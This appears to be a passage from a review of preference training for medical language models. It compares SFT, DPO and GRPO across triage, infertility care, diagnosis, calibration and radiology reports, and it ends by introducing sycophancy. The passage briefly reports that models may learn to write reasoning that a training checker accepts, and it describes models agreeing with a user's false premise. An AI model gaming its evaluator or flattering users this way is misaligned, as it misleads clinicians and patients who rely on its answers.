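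The table gives F1 scores (from 0 to 1) for classification and triage, the share of correct answers for the exam questions, and an average mark out of 5 for the summaries. The P values are for the difference between DPO and SFT. Because there were five outcomes, the researchers counted only values below .01 as significant.

| Task | Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
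| Classification | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | .55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >.99 |
| Clinical reasoning | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | .003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | .004 |
| Summarisation | Llama3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <.001 |
| Triage: who should reply | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 | <.001 |
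| Triage: urgency | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >.99 |

DPO was significantly better than SFT in seven of the ten comparisons. On the exam questions, it added about 33 correct answers out of 410 for Llama3 and 29 for Mistral.

Mistral's F1 score after SFT on this task is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 0.52 and its main text gives 0.58. The untrained model scored 0.49, and the P value for the change was above .99, which means that SFT corrected about as many wrong answers as it introduced. That fits 0.52 better, although an F1 score can change even when the number of correct answers does not. DPO therefore improved on SFT by either 0.14 or 0.08.

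DPO took two to four times as much computing as SFT (the abstract says two to three). For example, 1,000 training steps on summaries took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO on a single graphics processor. DPO came after SFT, so using both takes three to five times as much computing as SFT alone. DPO also has more settings to try, because SFT has no β. Savage and colleagues tested four learning rates and three values of β, which makes up to 12 combinations for DPO. Even so, a run of under three hours costs little compared with having a physician grade 2,400 messages.

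### Does DPO bring deeper understanding?

Savage and colleagues hypothesise that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, which is enough for a task with a clear rule. DPO also trains on wrong answers, and they think the contrast between right and wrong answers lets the model recognise more complex patterns. Their own results give several reasons to doubt this hypothesis.

Both models already scored 0.97 or 0.98 on the classification task after SFT, which left DPO almost no room to improve them. SFT was sufficient for this task, but we can't infer from this result whether DPO would help on a simple task that models had learned less well through SFT.

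Triage is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Each triage decision has only two possible answers, so if the physician marked a message as urgent, the rejected answer was "not urgent", which added no information to the SFT label. DPO must have made better use of the same labels, possibly because SFT had used them badly. SFT on 1,300 labelled messages left both models close to their untrained scores, which is surprising for a choice between two options. More SFT with different settings might have achieved part of what DPO did.

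A control with the same amount of additional SFT would have tested this. Savage and colleagues chose the length of each run by finding where validation error levelled off, which makes it less likely that they stopped SFT too early. But the missing control still matters, because in the medical imaging experiments described earlier, ordinary DPO was often no better than a comparable amount of extra SFT.

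Training on the same urgency labels also affected the two models differently, raising Llama3's score from 0.79 to 0.91 but lowering Mistral's from 0.87 to 0.85. If task complexity determined whether DPO helps, both should have improved. Mistral had less room to improve, which may be the simpler explanation.

The exam results may partly reflect the form of the answers. Untrained Llama3 got only 7% right, but *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* reports 63.7% for a slightly later version of the same model when it was shown answer options for questions from the same exam collection. Multiple choice is easier, and guessing helps, but the gap is so large that the untrained model may often have failed to give one short answer. Both stages of training could have made it more likely to do so, as well as improving its medical reasoning.

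Only part of the study concerns expert judgement. The exam pairs matched correct answers from an answer key with random wrong options, and GPT-4 both supplied the preferred summaries and marked the results. Physicians supplied the labels for classification and triage, but no expert compared two answers and chose the better one in any task. The triage result is the closest to a test of expert preference, since it depends on one doctor's reading of written criteria. The study is good evidence that DPO can help a small model learn more from a few thousand labelled examples, but much weaker evidence of what doctors' preferences would add.

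### Infertility treatment: four methods on the same records

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* compares the methods on real treatment decisions. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) used the records of 8,201 patients from one hospital in Chengdu, China. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, scan reports and history, the model had to make five decisions:

- the type of infertility (primary, secondary or other)
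- the initial diagnosis, in free text
- the treatment strategy, from 11 options
- the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, from 12 options
- the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that stimulates them.

The model also had to explain its reasoning. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the decisions came from the patients' own doctors, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each decision, guided by six examples that two physicians had prepared. The starting model was OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3.

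The researchers then tried three ways to improve the SFT model. Two of these, DPO and GRPO, used 1,678 examples from the training records, chosen to include rare treatments and ones the SFT model often confused. The DPO data paired the SFT model's own answers with the doctors' recorded decisions, so the expert signal was what a doctor had prescribed rather than a choice between answers. The third, prompting, involved no further training; the researchers put treatment guidelines in the prompt and told the model to use them only when unsure.

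GRPO's reward combined four of the five decisions:

0.2 × infertility type + 0.3 × treatment strategy + 0.3 × drug regimen + 0.2 × dose

The first three parts each score 1 if they match the record and 0 otherwise. The dose part allows partial credit because doctors usually adjust the dose in steps of 25 international units (IU). A dose within 25 IU of the recorded one scores 1, a dose more than 25 but at most 50 IU away scores 0.5, and anything further away scores 0. Suppose the recorded dose is 225 IU, and the model gets the infertility type and strategy right but chooses the wrong regimen and proposes 175 IU. Its reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The initial diagnosis and the reasoning add nothing to the reward. The team chose the weights on clinical grounds and did not test other weights.

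These are the results for 821 patients whose records played no part in training:

| | SFT | Prompting | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.57% | 90.83% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| **Average of these three** | **76.69%** | **75.01%** | **76.04%** | **77.14%** |
| Initial diagnosis, partial match | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
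| Initial diagnosis, exact match | 16.08% | 16.09% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Average dose error (IU) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

GRPO has the highest average accuracy, but its lead over SFT is less than half a percentage point. It chose 22 more treatment strategies correctly than SFT but 11 fewer regimens, a net gain of 11 correct decisions out of 2,463. The improvement in strategy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = .118).

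The changes in accuracy also don't correspond to the reward weights. Regimen and dose made up half of the reward, but GRPO was slightly worse than SFT on both. Exact matches for the initial diagnosis, which earned no reward, improved more than any rewarded decision. GPT-4o judged those matches, so some of the improvement may come from wording that GPT-4o was more likely to count as a match.

The regimen scores are less impressive than they look. A model that recommended one regimen to everybody and was right 63.7% of the time would have a macro-F1 of about 6.5% over the 12 regimens. The SFT model's macro-F1 was 7.75% and the GRPO model's was 6.87%, so both must have recommended the most common regimen to nearly everyone. Neither DPO nor GRPO did much to change that.

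#### How DPO collapsed

DPO's average of 76.04% hides a serious failure, because the average leaves out the initial diagnosis. On that field, the share of answers with at least a partial match fell by 46 percentage points after a single pass through the data. Liu and colleagues also tried longer training, to check whether DPO had simply needed more of it:

| Passes through the data | Infertility type | Treatment strategy | Drug regimen | Dose error (IU) |
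|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 45.1 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | 38% | 55.5 |
| Up to 10, with early stopping | 53.6% | 9.4% | 18% | 58.5 |

The model was right 12% of the time, whereas recommending standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to every patient would have been right for 59% of them. Forgetting its earlier training therefore cannot fully explain the model's low accuracy. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, because the two answers in many pairs were probably very similar. At least 700 of the examples came from answers with a single wrong decision, and another 300 came from answers with none.

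The collapse happened even though the settings were cautious by the standards of other medical models. β was 0.3 rather than the usual 0.1, and the learning rate was a hundredth of the one used for SFT. Stopping training when validation loss stopped improving did not prevent the collapse either. A developer who checked only the three sorted decisions after one pass would have thought the model was fine.

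#### Which patients gained from GRPO

Most of GRPO's improvement in treatment strategy came from the most common treatment. The GRPO model correctly recommended standard IVF for 443 of the 483 patients who had received it, 25 more than the SFT model. But it identified only 52 of the 96 patients who had received standard ICSI, nine fewer than the SFT model. In ICSI, an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg, usually because of a problem with the sperm. Liu and colleagues point out that the records gave semen results only in free text, while most of the structured data described the woman. They also suggest that rewarding correct final decisions may favour common choices over unusual ones.

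The results for rare treatments come from very few patients. For a form of embryo testing for single-gene diseases, the F1 score rose from 56.0% to 76.9%, because the model got ten of 16 patients right instead of seven. For patients who had both IVF and ICSI, the number it got right fell from one of 16 to none, although the team had deliberately included 25 such cases in the training data.

#### What the specialists preferred

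Two specialists in reproductive medicine, who also co-authored the paper, reviewed the SFT and GRPO models' answers to 100 cases without being told which model had written each answer. They did not review the DPO model's answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average scores were slightly higher for SFT on diagnostic accuracy (4.04 against 3.99), reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and feasibility of the treatment (4.21 against 4.09). None of these differences was significant after correction, though the differences in reasoning and feasibility came close (P = .07 and .06).

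The specialists also chose the best of three answers to each case, which were the SFT model's, the GRPO model's and the plan in the patient's record. The recorded plan came with reasoning that GPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. They chose the SFT model's answer 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% and the recorded plan 22.6%.

All the accuracy tests treat the recorded plan as the correct answer, but the specialists chose it least often. Their feasibility scores also hardly depended on whether the dose matched the record. The SFT model's plans averaged 4.23 when the dose matched exactly and 4.19 when it did not. The specialists may have thought several plans were equally good, or cared more about the quality of the explanation than about the dose. Either way, the accuracy tests and the specialists were already measuring different things before GRPO training.

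### How strong is the "alignment paradox"?

Liu and colleagues define the alignment paradox as training that makes a model measurably more accurate but lowers doctors' opinion of its reasoning and treatment plans. The mechanism is plausible, because the reward depended only on final decisions and so did nothing to preserve the quality of the explanation. The evidence that the paradox occurred here is much weaker.

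The paradox exists only if accuracy really rose while doctors' opinion of the answers really fell. In this study, the net gain in accuracy was 11 decisions out of 2,463, with no significant difference on any of them. The specialists' scores for individual qualities don't establish that their opinion fell, so the evidence for a fall depends on which answers they chose as best.

Those choices differed greatly between the two reviewers. One preferred SFT to GRPO in 77.5% of direct comparisons and the other in only 54%, which chance could easily produce in 100 cases. They gave the same score on 41% of their ratings, with a weighted kappa of only 0.05. Most of the scores were 4s, which lowers kappa, but the other measures of agreement the researchers calculated were also low. The paper's margin of error for SFT's 51.2% runs from 44.2% to 58.1%. That is about the range 200 independent judgements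 would give, but these judgements came from two people reviewing the same 100 cases.

The decline on ICSI patients is a loss of accuracy for one group, so it cannot show that accuracy and doctors' opinions moved in opposite directions. The researchers count it as further, independent support, and it is independent of the reviewers. The specialists also flagged unsupported statements slightly less often in GRPO's answers than in SFT's, which doesn't fit a general decline in clinical quality.

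The remaining evidence is that one specialist clearly preferred the SFT model's answers and another leaned slightly the same way. The paper calls its clinical findings exploratory. The rubric experiments described earlier give firmer evidence that answers can get worse while their scores rise, although the judges in those experiments were other models. A better test of the paradox would need a method that clearly improves accuracy and several reviewers who had no part in the work.

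### When preference training is one part of a recipe

Papers on finished medical models often report larger gains than these two studies. Most compare the whole model with its competitors, so the gains include the effects of the base model, the medical text and supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

#### MedFound

*A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025) introduced MedFound, a model with 176 billion parameters. Its developers pre-trained it on medical text and real clinical records, fine-tuned it on doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and then used preference training to bring it closer to standard clinical practice. They report that it outperformed other models on common and rare diseases in eight specialties, and that ablation studies (which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) supported the usefulness of the key components.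 The comparison with other models doesn't show how much of MedFound's advantage came from preference training rather than from its size or its access to clinical records.

Xu and colleagues later tested MedFound on cases that began with only a patient's vague complaint, so the model had to ask for everything else. It diagnosed 35.8% of the 1,500 real cases in ClinicalBench, while Llama-3-70B, a smaller general-purpose model, diagnosed 38.9%. This is not good evidence against preference training either, because MedFound's developers had not built it for this kind of conversation. Xu and colleagues also mention only the pre-training of the version they tested, so it may not have been the one trained on preferences.

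#### DxDirector

Xu and colleagues built DxDirector-7B for this kind of case. At each step, the model selects what to find out next, and it involves a doctor only for what a program cannot do, such as an examination or a blood test. The team continued pre-training Llama-2-7B on millions of medical papers and abstracts, ran SFT on 10,178 worked cases, and then used DPO on individual steps.

For the DPO stage, the model proposed three possible next steps at each point in a case. A step that led to a wrong diagnosis scored 0. A step that led to the right one scored 10 divided by the number of requests to the doctor, so two requests gave 5 and five gave 2. Each preference pair set a higher-scoring step against a lower-scoring one, with no doctor judging the steps. Because each extra request lowers the score, a right diagnosis after one test ranks above the same diagnosis after four, even if the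 other three tests would have ruled out something dangerous.

| Cases | DxDirector-7B | Best competing model | MedFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 36.2% | 33.0% (o3-mini) | 24.0% |
| Difficult published cases | 38.4% | 30.8% (GPT-4o) | 26.4% |
| ClinicalBench | 63.5% | 47.3% (DeepSeek-R1) | 35.8% |

DxDirector needed about three requests per case. The commercial models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, needed between four and eight, and the other medical models often needed nearly ten. DPO probably helped most here, because its pairs rewarded short routes to the right diagnosis. But SFT had already taught DxDirector to work through cases in this format, while its competitors had only instructions in the prompt. Without results for the model before DPO, nobody can tell how much SFT and DPO each contributed.

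Language models also did most of the judging. In a test on 160 hospital cases, a GPT-4o program compared DxDirector's diagnoses with those of specialists. This comparison produced the finding that DxDirector could replace specialists in 75% of cardiovascular cases. Three physicians reviewed a tenth of the scores and ranked the models in much the same order. Their review supports the ranking more strongly than it supports the claim about replacing specialists.

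#### Aloe

*The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes four models built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. After SFT on medical data, the developers merged each model with Meta's or Alibaba's own version trained to follow instructions. Merging takes a weighted combination of the changes that two rounds of training made to the same base model. The developers then applied DPO to about 103,000 medical pairs ranked by GPT-4, 141,000 general pairs and 17,000 safety pairs. A final round of DPO used only attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers.

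The table compares the Aloe models with Meta's and Alibaba's own versions. Accuracy is the average score on several medical exams, and "successful attacks" is the share of malicious prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

| Base model | Accuracy, maker's version | Accuracy, Aloe | Successful attacks, maker's version | Successful attacks, Aloe | Merging weights, medical and maker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
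| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 67.9% | 17% | 22% | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 80.9% | 15% | 7% | 0.25 and 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.0% | 70.4% | 29% | 27% | 0.6 and 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.3% | 82.5% | 14% | 8% | 0.75 and 0.1 |

All four models were trained with DPO on the same data, but only the two Qwen models gained more than a point of accuracy. In those two, the merge gave far more weight to the medical version than to the developer's version. In Llama 3.1 70B, the developer's version had four times the weight of the medical one, and accuracy barely changed. The differences in accuracy therefore seem to come more from the merge or the base models than from DPO.

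DPO is a more likely cause of the drop in successful attacks, since its last round targeted them. Although the models were trained on the same preference pairs, attacks succeeded about half as often against the two large models, hardly less often against the small Qwen model, and more often against the small Llama model.

The developers also collected 695 preferences from 49 physicians, who compared the models' answers to health questions from Reddit. None of the six pairings of models produced a significant winner, including those between an Aloe model and its maker's own version. With about 116 choices per pairing, a model would have needed to win roughly 59% of them for the result to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest preference. The developers think the questions were easy for all four models.

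Comparisons between finished models can also make specialised training look less effective than it is. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that, apart from MedGemma-27B, medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. One of the medical models, Med42 v2-70B, had been trained with DPO. The researchers warn against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability.

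### Where gains recur

Improvements appear most often on tasks where the model must choose between several plausible actions and is still far from perfect after SFT. One example is deciding who should answer a patient's message. Another is interviewing a patient over several turns, which Li and colleagues' model did better after a mixture of DPO and SFT. GRPO also improved the choice of the next step in uncommon cases. For all these tasks, the preference pairs or the reward dealt with the same decision that the test measured. The large Aloe models' improved resistance to attacks also fits this pattern.

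Preference training usually improves written texts a little, as it did the summaries in Savage and colleagues' study and the colonoscopy reports in Zhou and colleagues' study. It is hard to say how much of either gain was clinical and how much was stylistic.

Preference training does not reliably improve recall of medical facts. Training on preference pairs in which the rejected answer was a random wrong option raised the exam scores of Savage and colleagues' models but lowered those of the two stronger models that Tanna and Jindal trained.

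Gains are also unlikely where SFT has already brought performance on a simple, rule-based task close to its limit, as with the definition of a urinary infection. Performance can fall on skills and patient groups that the training data covers poorly, and an average may not show it. This happened with ICSI patients under GRPO and with query sorting under DPO in Yuan's experiment with financial filings.

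Clinicians' ratings do not yet show a consistent pattern. Seven physicians gave higher scores to a model's colonoscopy reports after DPO, 49 physicians had no clear preference between the Aloe models and their makers' versions, and two specialists leaned towards the SFT version of an infertility treatment model over the GRPO version. Only the colonoscopy and infertility studies compared a model before and after preference training, and they used different methods on different tasks.

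## Confidence, fabrication and agreement with the user

A doctor cannot check every answer a model gives, so it helps if the model's confidence shows which ones are likely to be wrong. Accuracy does not measure this, because two models can both be right 80% of the time when one is less confident in its wrong answers and the other is equally confident in all its answers.

### Measuring calibration

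Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 with 70% confidence and gets 65 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each group is half of the total, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

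A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. The model in the example is right 72.5% of the time, so its ECE would be zero if it reported 72.5% confidence for every answer. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.59 for the model in the example and 0.5 for one that always reports 72.5%.

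Researchers obtain confidence scores in several ways. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Other researchers ask the model to write a number such as "90%", or sample several answers and count how many agree. These methods can give different scores for the same answer, so a low ECE with one method is little evidence of a low ECE with another.

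### Why rewards favour certainty

Suppose that "no" is the right answer in 70% of the cases that a model cannot tell apart, and "yes" is right in the rest. If the model gives "no" a probability of q, its average loss under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is −[0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)]. This is lowest when q is 0.7, so the loss rewards a probability that matches how often "no" is right.

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "no" is right 70% of the time and the model answers "no" with probability q, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. Answering "no" 70% of the time gives an average of 0.58, and always answering "no" gives 0.70. The KL penalty limits the shift towards always answering "no", but often not by much. If the reference model gives "no" a probability of 70% and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.04,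 the value used in DeepSeekMath, the best policy has odds of about 51,000 to 1 in favour of "no".

DPO has a similar effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that it fits the probability that one answer beats another, not the probability of the answer itself. With the usual β of 0.1, even a two-to-one majority of experts can make the optimal policy almost certain to give the answer the majority prefers.

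SFT trains a model to match how often each answer appears in its training data, even if the most common answer is medically wrong. If three-quarters of the records of patients like the nursing-home resident show a course of antibiotics, SFT on those records will teach the model to give that wrong answer a probability of about 75%, which is a well-calibrated prediction of what doctors do.

### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same tasks

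Two studies from early 2026 compared the methods directly, and neither used medical questions. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models on 500 common-sense questions or on 500 prompts to sort into safe and unsafe. They tested each model on more examples from the same dataset and on a second dataset of the same type. Confidence was the probability of the token that gave the decision. These are the averages over the three models and four datasets:

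| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 86.3% | 0.085 |

Ordinary GRPO was about 3 points more accurate than SFT but had twice the expected calibration error. Its error was lower than the untrained models', mostly because accuracy had risen. Most of its answers still had a confidence close to 100%.

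The results are not fully comparable, because the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the SFT models gave only the decision. Two further experiments suggest that this difference matters. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the untrained models, and in at least 94% of them the decision had a probability above 0.99. GRPO therefore had very few lower-confidence answers to reinforce. When the team replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model switched its decision in 92 to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. The final token seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability shows whether the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether it is right. By this measure, a model that reasons first may look overconfident however its developers trained it.

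Xie, Liu and Yao trained Qwen3-4B with each of the three methods on the same data. The seven tasks covered yes-or-no questions about a passage, news topics, common sense, sentence completion, school mathematics, and trivia with and without a supporting text. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
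|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper concludes that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in its results neither method raised the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. SFT did much better on both measures. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment is good evidence that SFT can correct overconfidence, but weak evidence that GRPO or DPO would make a well-calibrated model less reliable.

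Medical developers usually run SFT first, but neither study tested that order. SFT does not guarantee good calibration either. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on general exam questions after pre-training, but the versions post-trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO were all clearly overconfident. SFT may calibrate a model only for the kinds of question in its training data.

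Poor calibration makes confidence thresholds less useful. Xie and colleagues had their models look up a source whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions looked up from 25% to only 31% in the original model, but from 2% to 84% after SFT. With the SFT model, but not the original, a hospital could set a threshold that sends the more doubtful half of its cases to a doctor.

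### Rewards that score confidence

One remedy is to have the model state its confidence, c, and to include it in the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a common version:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 at a confidence of 0.95 but only 0.09 at 0.3. The model scores higher on average when it states its confidence honestly. If it is right 70% of the time, it averages 0.49 by stating 0.7 and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

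Training may still fail to find the honest value, because GRPO can reinforce only the confidence values that the model writes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-step training run on trivia questions with this type of reward. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little tuning, so better settings might have worked.

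Yaldiz and colleagues adjusted the decision token directly. Their extra term pushed all the options' probabilities towards equality when an answer was wrong and towards certainty when it was right. This reduced the ECE from 0.133 to 0.085 without lowering average accuracy (last row of their results above).

Developers are trying the same idea on medical images. *CARE* (2026) uses SFT, then a confidence-aware form of GRPO. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, argue against training answers and confidence together, because doing so can interfere with learning the answers and push stated confidence towards 0 or 1. They used GRPO only to reward correct, properly formatted answers, then froze the model so that its answers did not change. Small additional networks learned to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal activations just before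 and just after it answered. In two small models, these predictions were better calibrated than stated confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The same team also tested whether the model's confidence depends on the image. They replaced an image with one that changes the correct answer to the same question, and looked at cases where the model was right about the first image and wrong about the second. If the model's confidence doesn't fall in those cases, that confidence probably comes from the wording of the question. A model that is confident about every question on enlarged hearts, whatever the X-ray shows, could still have a good ECE.

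### Recalibration after training

Correcting a model's confidence after training takes less compute than retraining it. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores for the options by a number before converting them to probabilities. With two options, dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81%. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the options doesn't change.

Developers normally choose the divisor using questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues instead chose it by comparing the post-trained model with its pre-trained version, which requires no answers. They tested this on MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions:

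| Model | ECE before | ECE after, without answers | ECE after, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37.1% | 12.9% | 6.9% |

Both versions removed most of the error. Known answers clearly helped two of the three models, so a hospital with some checked cases should use them.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about medical images. All were overconfident. The largest Qwen model was right 65% of the time, but its average confidence was 95%. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated, and no style of prompt consistently helped.

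*Platt scaling*, which fits a curve from confidence to observed accuracy, worked much better. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The error fell only to about 0.10 on a version of the ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group, which Byun and colleagues consider more reliable for very overconfident models.

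Platt scaling cannot improve the AUROC, because it never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. Byun and colleagues therefore added a second signal. They sampled ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, and used the two sets to estimate whether the answer was based on the image. Across all eight models, this raised the AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by 7.3 on open questions. The method needed only 100 to 200 labelled examples to reach nearly its full effect.

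These results suggest that when preference training distorts a model's confidence, a developer can correct much of the distortion without retraining the model. But Luo's and Byun's teams used general-purpose models, so the results don't measure how much medical preference training distorts confidence.

### Examinations that never took place

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with earlier ones, so their reports often contain phrases such as "unchanged" and "has worsened". A model trained to imitate those reports writes the same phrases even when it has only one image, so the comparison is made up. A reader told only that the heart is "unchanged" also can't tell whether it is enlarged.

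Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used DPO to reduce a model's references to earlier examinations that it had invented. They took about 20,000 real chest X-ray reports that contained the letters "compar" and had GPT-4 remove the references to earlier examinations. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". The edited report was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one. Some versions of the loss gave the unchanged lines half weight or none, to avoid penalising correct findings in the rejected reports.

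The DPO models wrote 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines mentioning earlier examinations, and automatic measures of clinical accuracy held steady, even though GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of such references from the training reports. The researchers counted references using a list of key terms drawn up with radiologists, so they could have missed unusual wordings. A radiologist or a trainee also checked 33 cases without knowing which model had written each report.

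The fault suited DPO well because it was common, easy to recognise and confined to a few phrases, so a program could produce thousands of pairs that differed in little else. Vahdati and colleagues describe DPO as training on expert preferences and later chose this work as their radiology example, but GPT-4 had made the pairs and no expert had compared the answers. FIRE-MPO later applied the same focus on the altered words to wrong findings in general.

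### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

An answer can be right without any support from the patient's record, like the earlier one that withheld antibiotics because of a misread culture. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, separate the two questions:

| The evidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| supports the reasoning | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| does neither clearly | Weakly supported | Unsupported error |
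| contradicts the reasoning | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

EvidenceRL is a form of GRPO that rewards both support and correctness. A separate language model compares the answer's reasoning with each part of the patient's record, such as the physical examination or a scan report. For each part, it estimates the probability that the text supports the reasoning and subtracts the probability that the text contradicts it. The strongest result in either direction becomes the support score, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward is:

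format + correctness + 2 × (support score + 1)/2

Format and correctness are each worth at most 1. With these weights, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. A well-formatted wrong answer with a support score of 0.9 earns 2.9, while a right one with a support score of −0.9 earns 2.1. Tamo and colleagues gave support the most weight because it was their main aim.

They trained models on 3,700 intensive-care cases with heart disease and tested them on 1,000 others. The comparison included SFT, and a version of DPO that preferred the best-supported answers whether or not they were right. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

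| Training | Diagnosis score (F1) | Evidence-based | Lucky guesses | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 31.8% | 6.2% | 11.6% |
| SFT | 49.1 | 41.3% | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| DPO on support | 38.7 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| EvidenceRL | 54.5 | 61.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

SFT made the diagnoses more accurate but also doubled the share of lucky guesses, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown. EvidenceRL improved every measure in the table. The support reward slightly lowered the diagnosis score, which reached 57.5 when GRPO was used without it.

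This was the most favourable of the five models. With two of the three Gemma models, the DPO version produced a higher share of evidence-based diagnoses than EvidenceRL (47.6% against 42.4%, and 48.5% against 44.4%) at nearly the same diagnosis score. DPO's preferred answers could come from any of several models, so weaker models may have benefited from imitating stronger ones.

The size of the gains also depends on which model checks the support. The figures above come from the same model that supplied the support score in training, and they show hallucinations falling by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points across the five models. When Tamo and colleagues repeated the check with a different model, every measure still improved, but hallucinations fell by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. They attribute the difference to the second model's lack of medical training. That is possible, but the trained models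 may also have learned to write reasoning that the first checker accepts.

On bar-exam questions, EvidenceRL raised the share of evidence-based answers from 18.8% to 41.0% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and cut lucky guesses from 12.8% to 4.3%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error on a test of 173 questions.

A well-supported recommendation can still be wrong if the evidence is wrong. For example, the resident's notes might contain the entry "urinary infection, antibiotics started" when the diagnosis was mistaken, and this would support a recommendation to continue the course. When there isn't enough evidence in the record to answer the question, it may be better for the model to decline, and some developers of legal AI reward this directly.

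### Agreement with the user

The resident's daughter writes, "Mum's urine test came back positive, so she needs antibiotics. Which one is best?" A model that just names a drug has accepted the false premise that a positive test alone means she needs antibiotics. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with what the user says or wants when a correction is needed.

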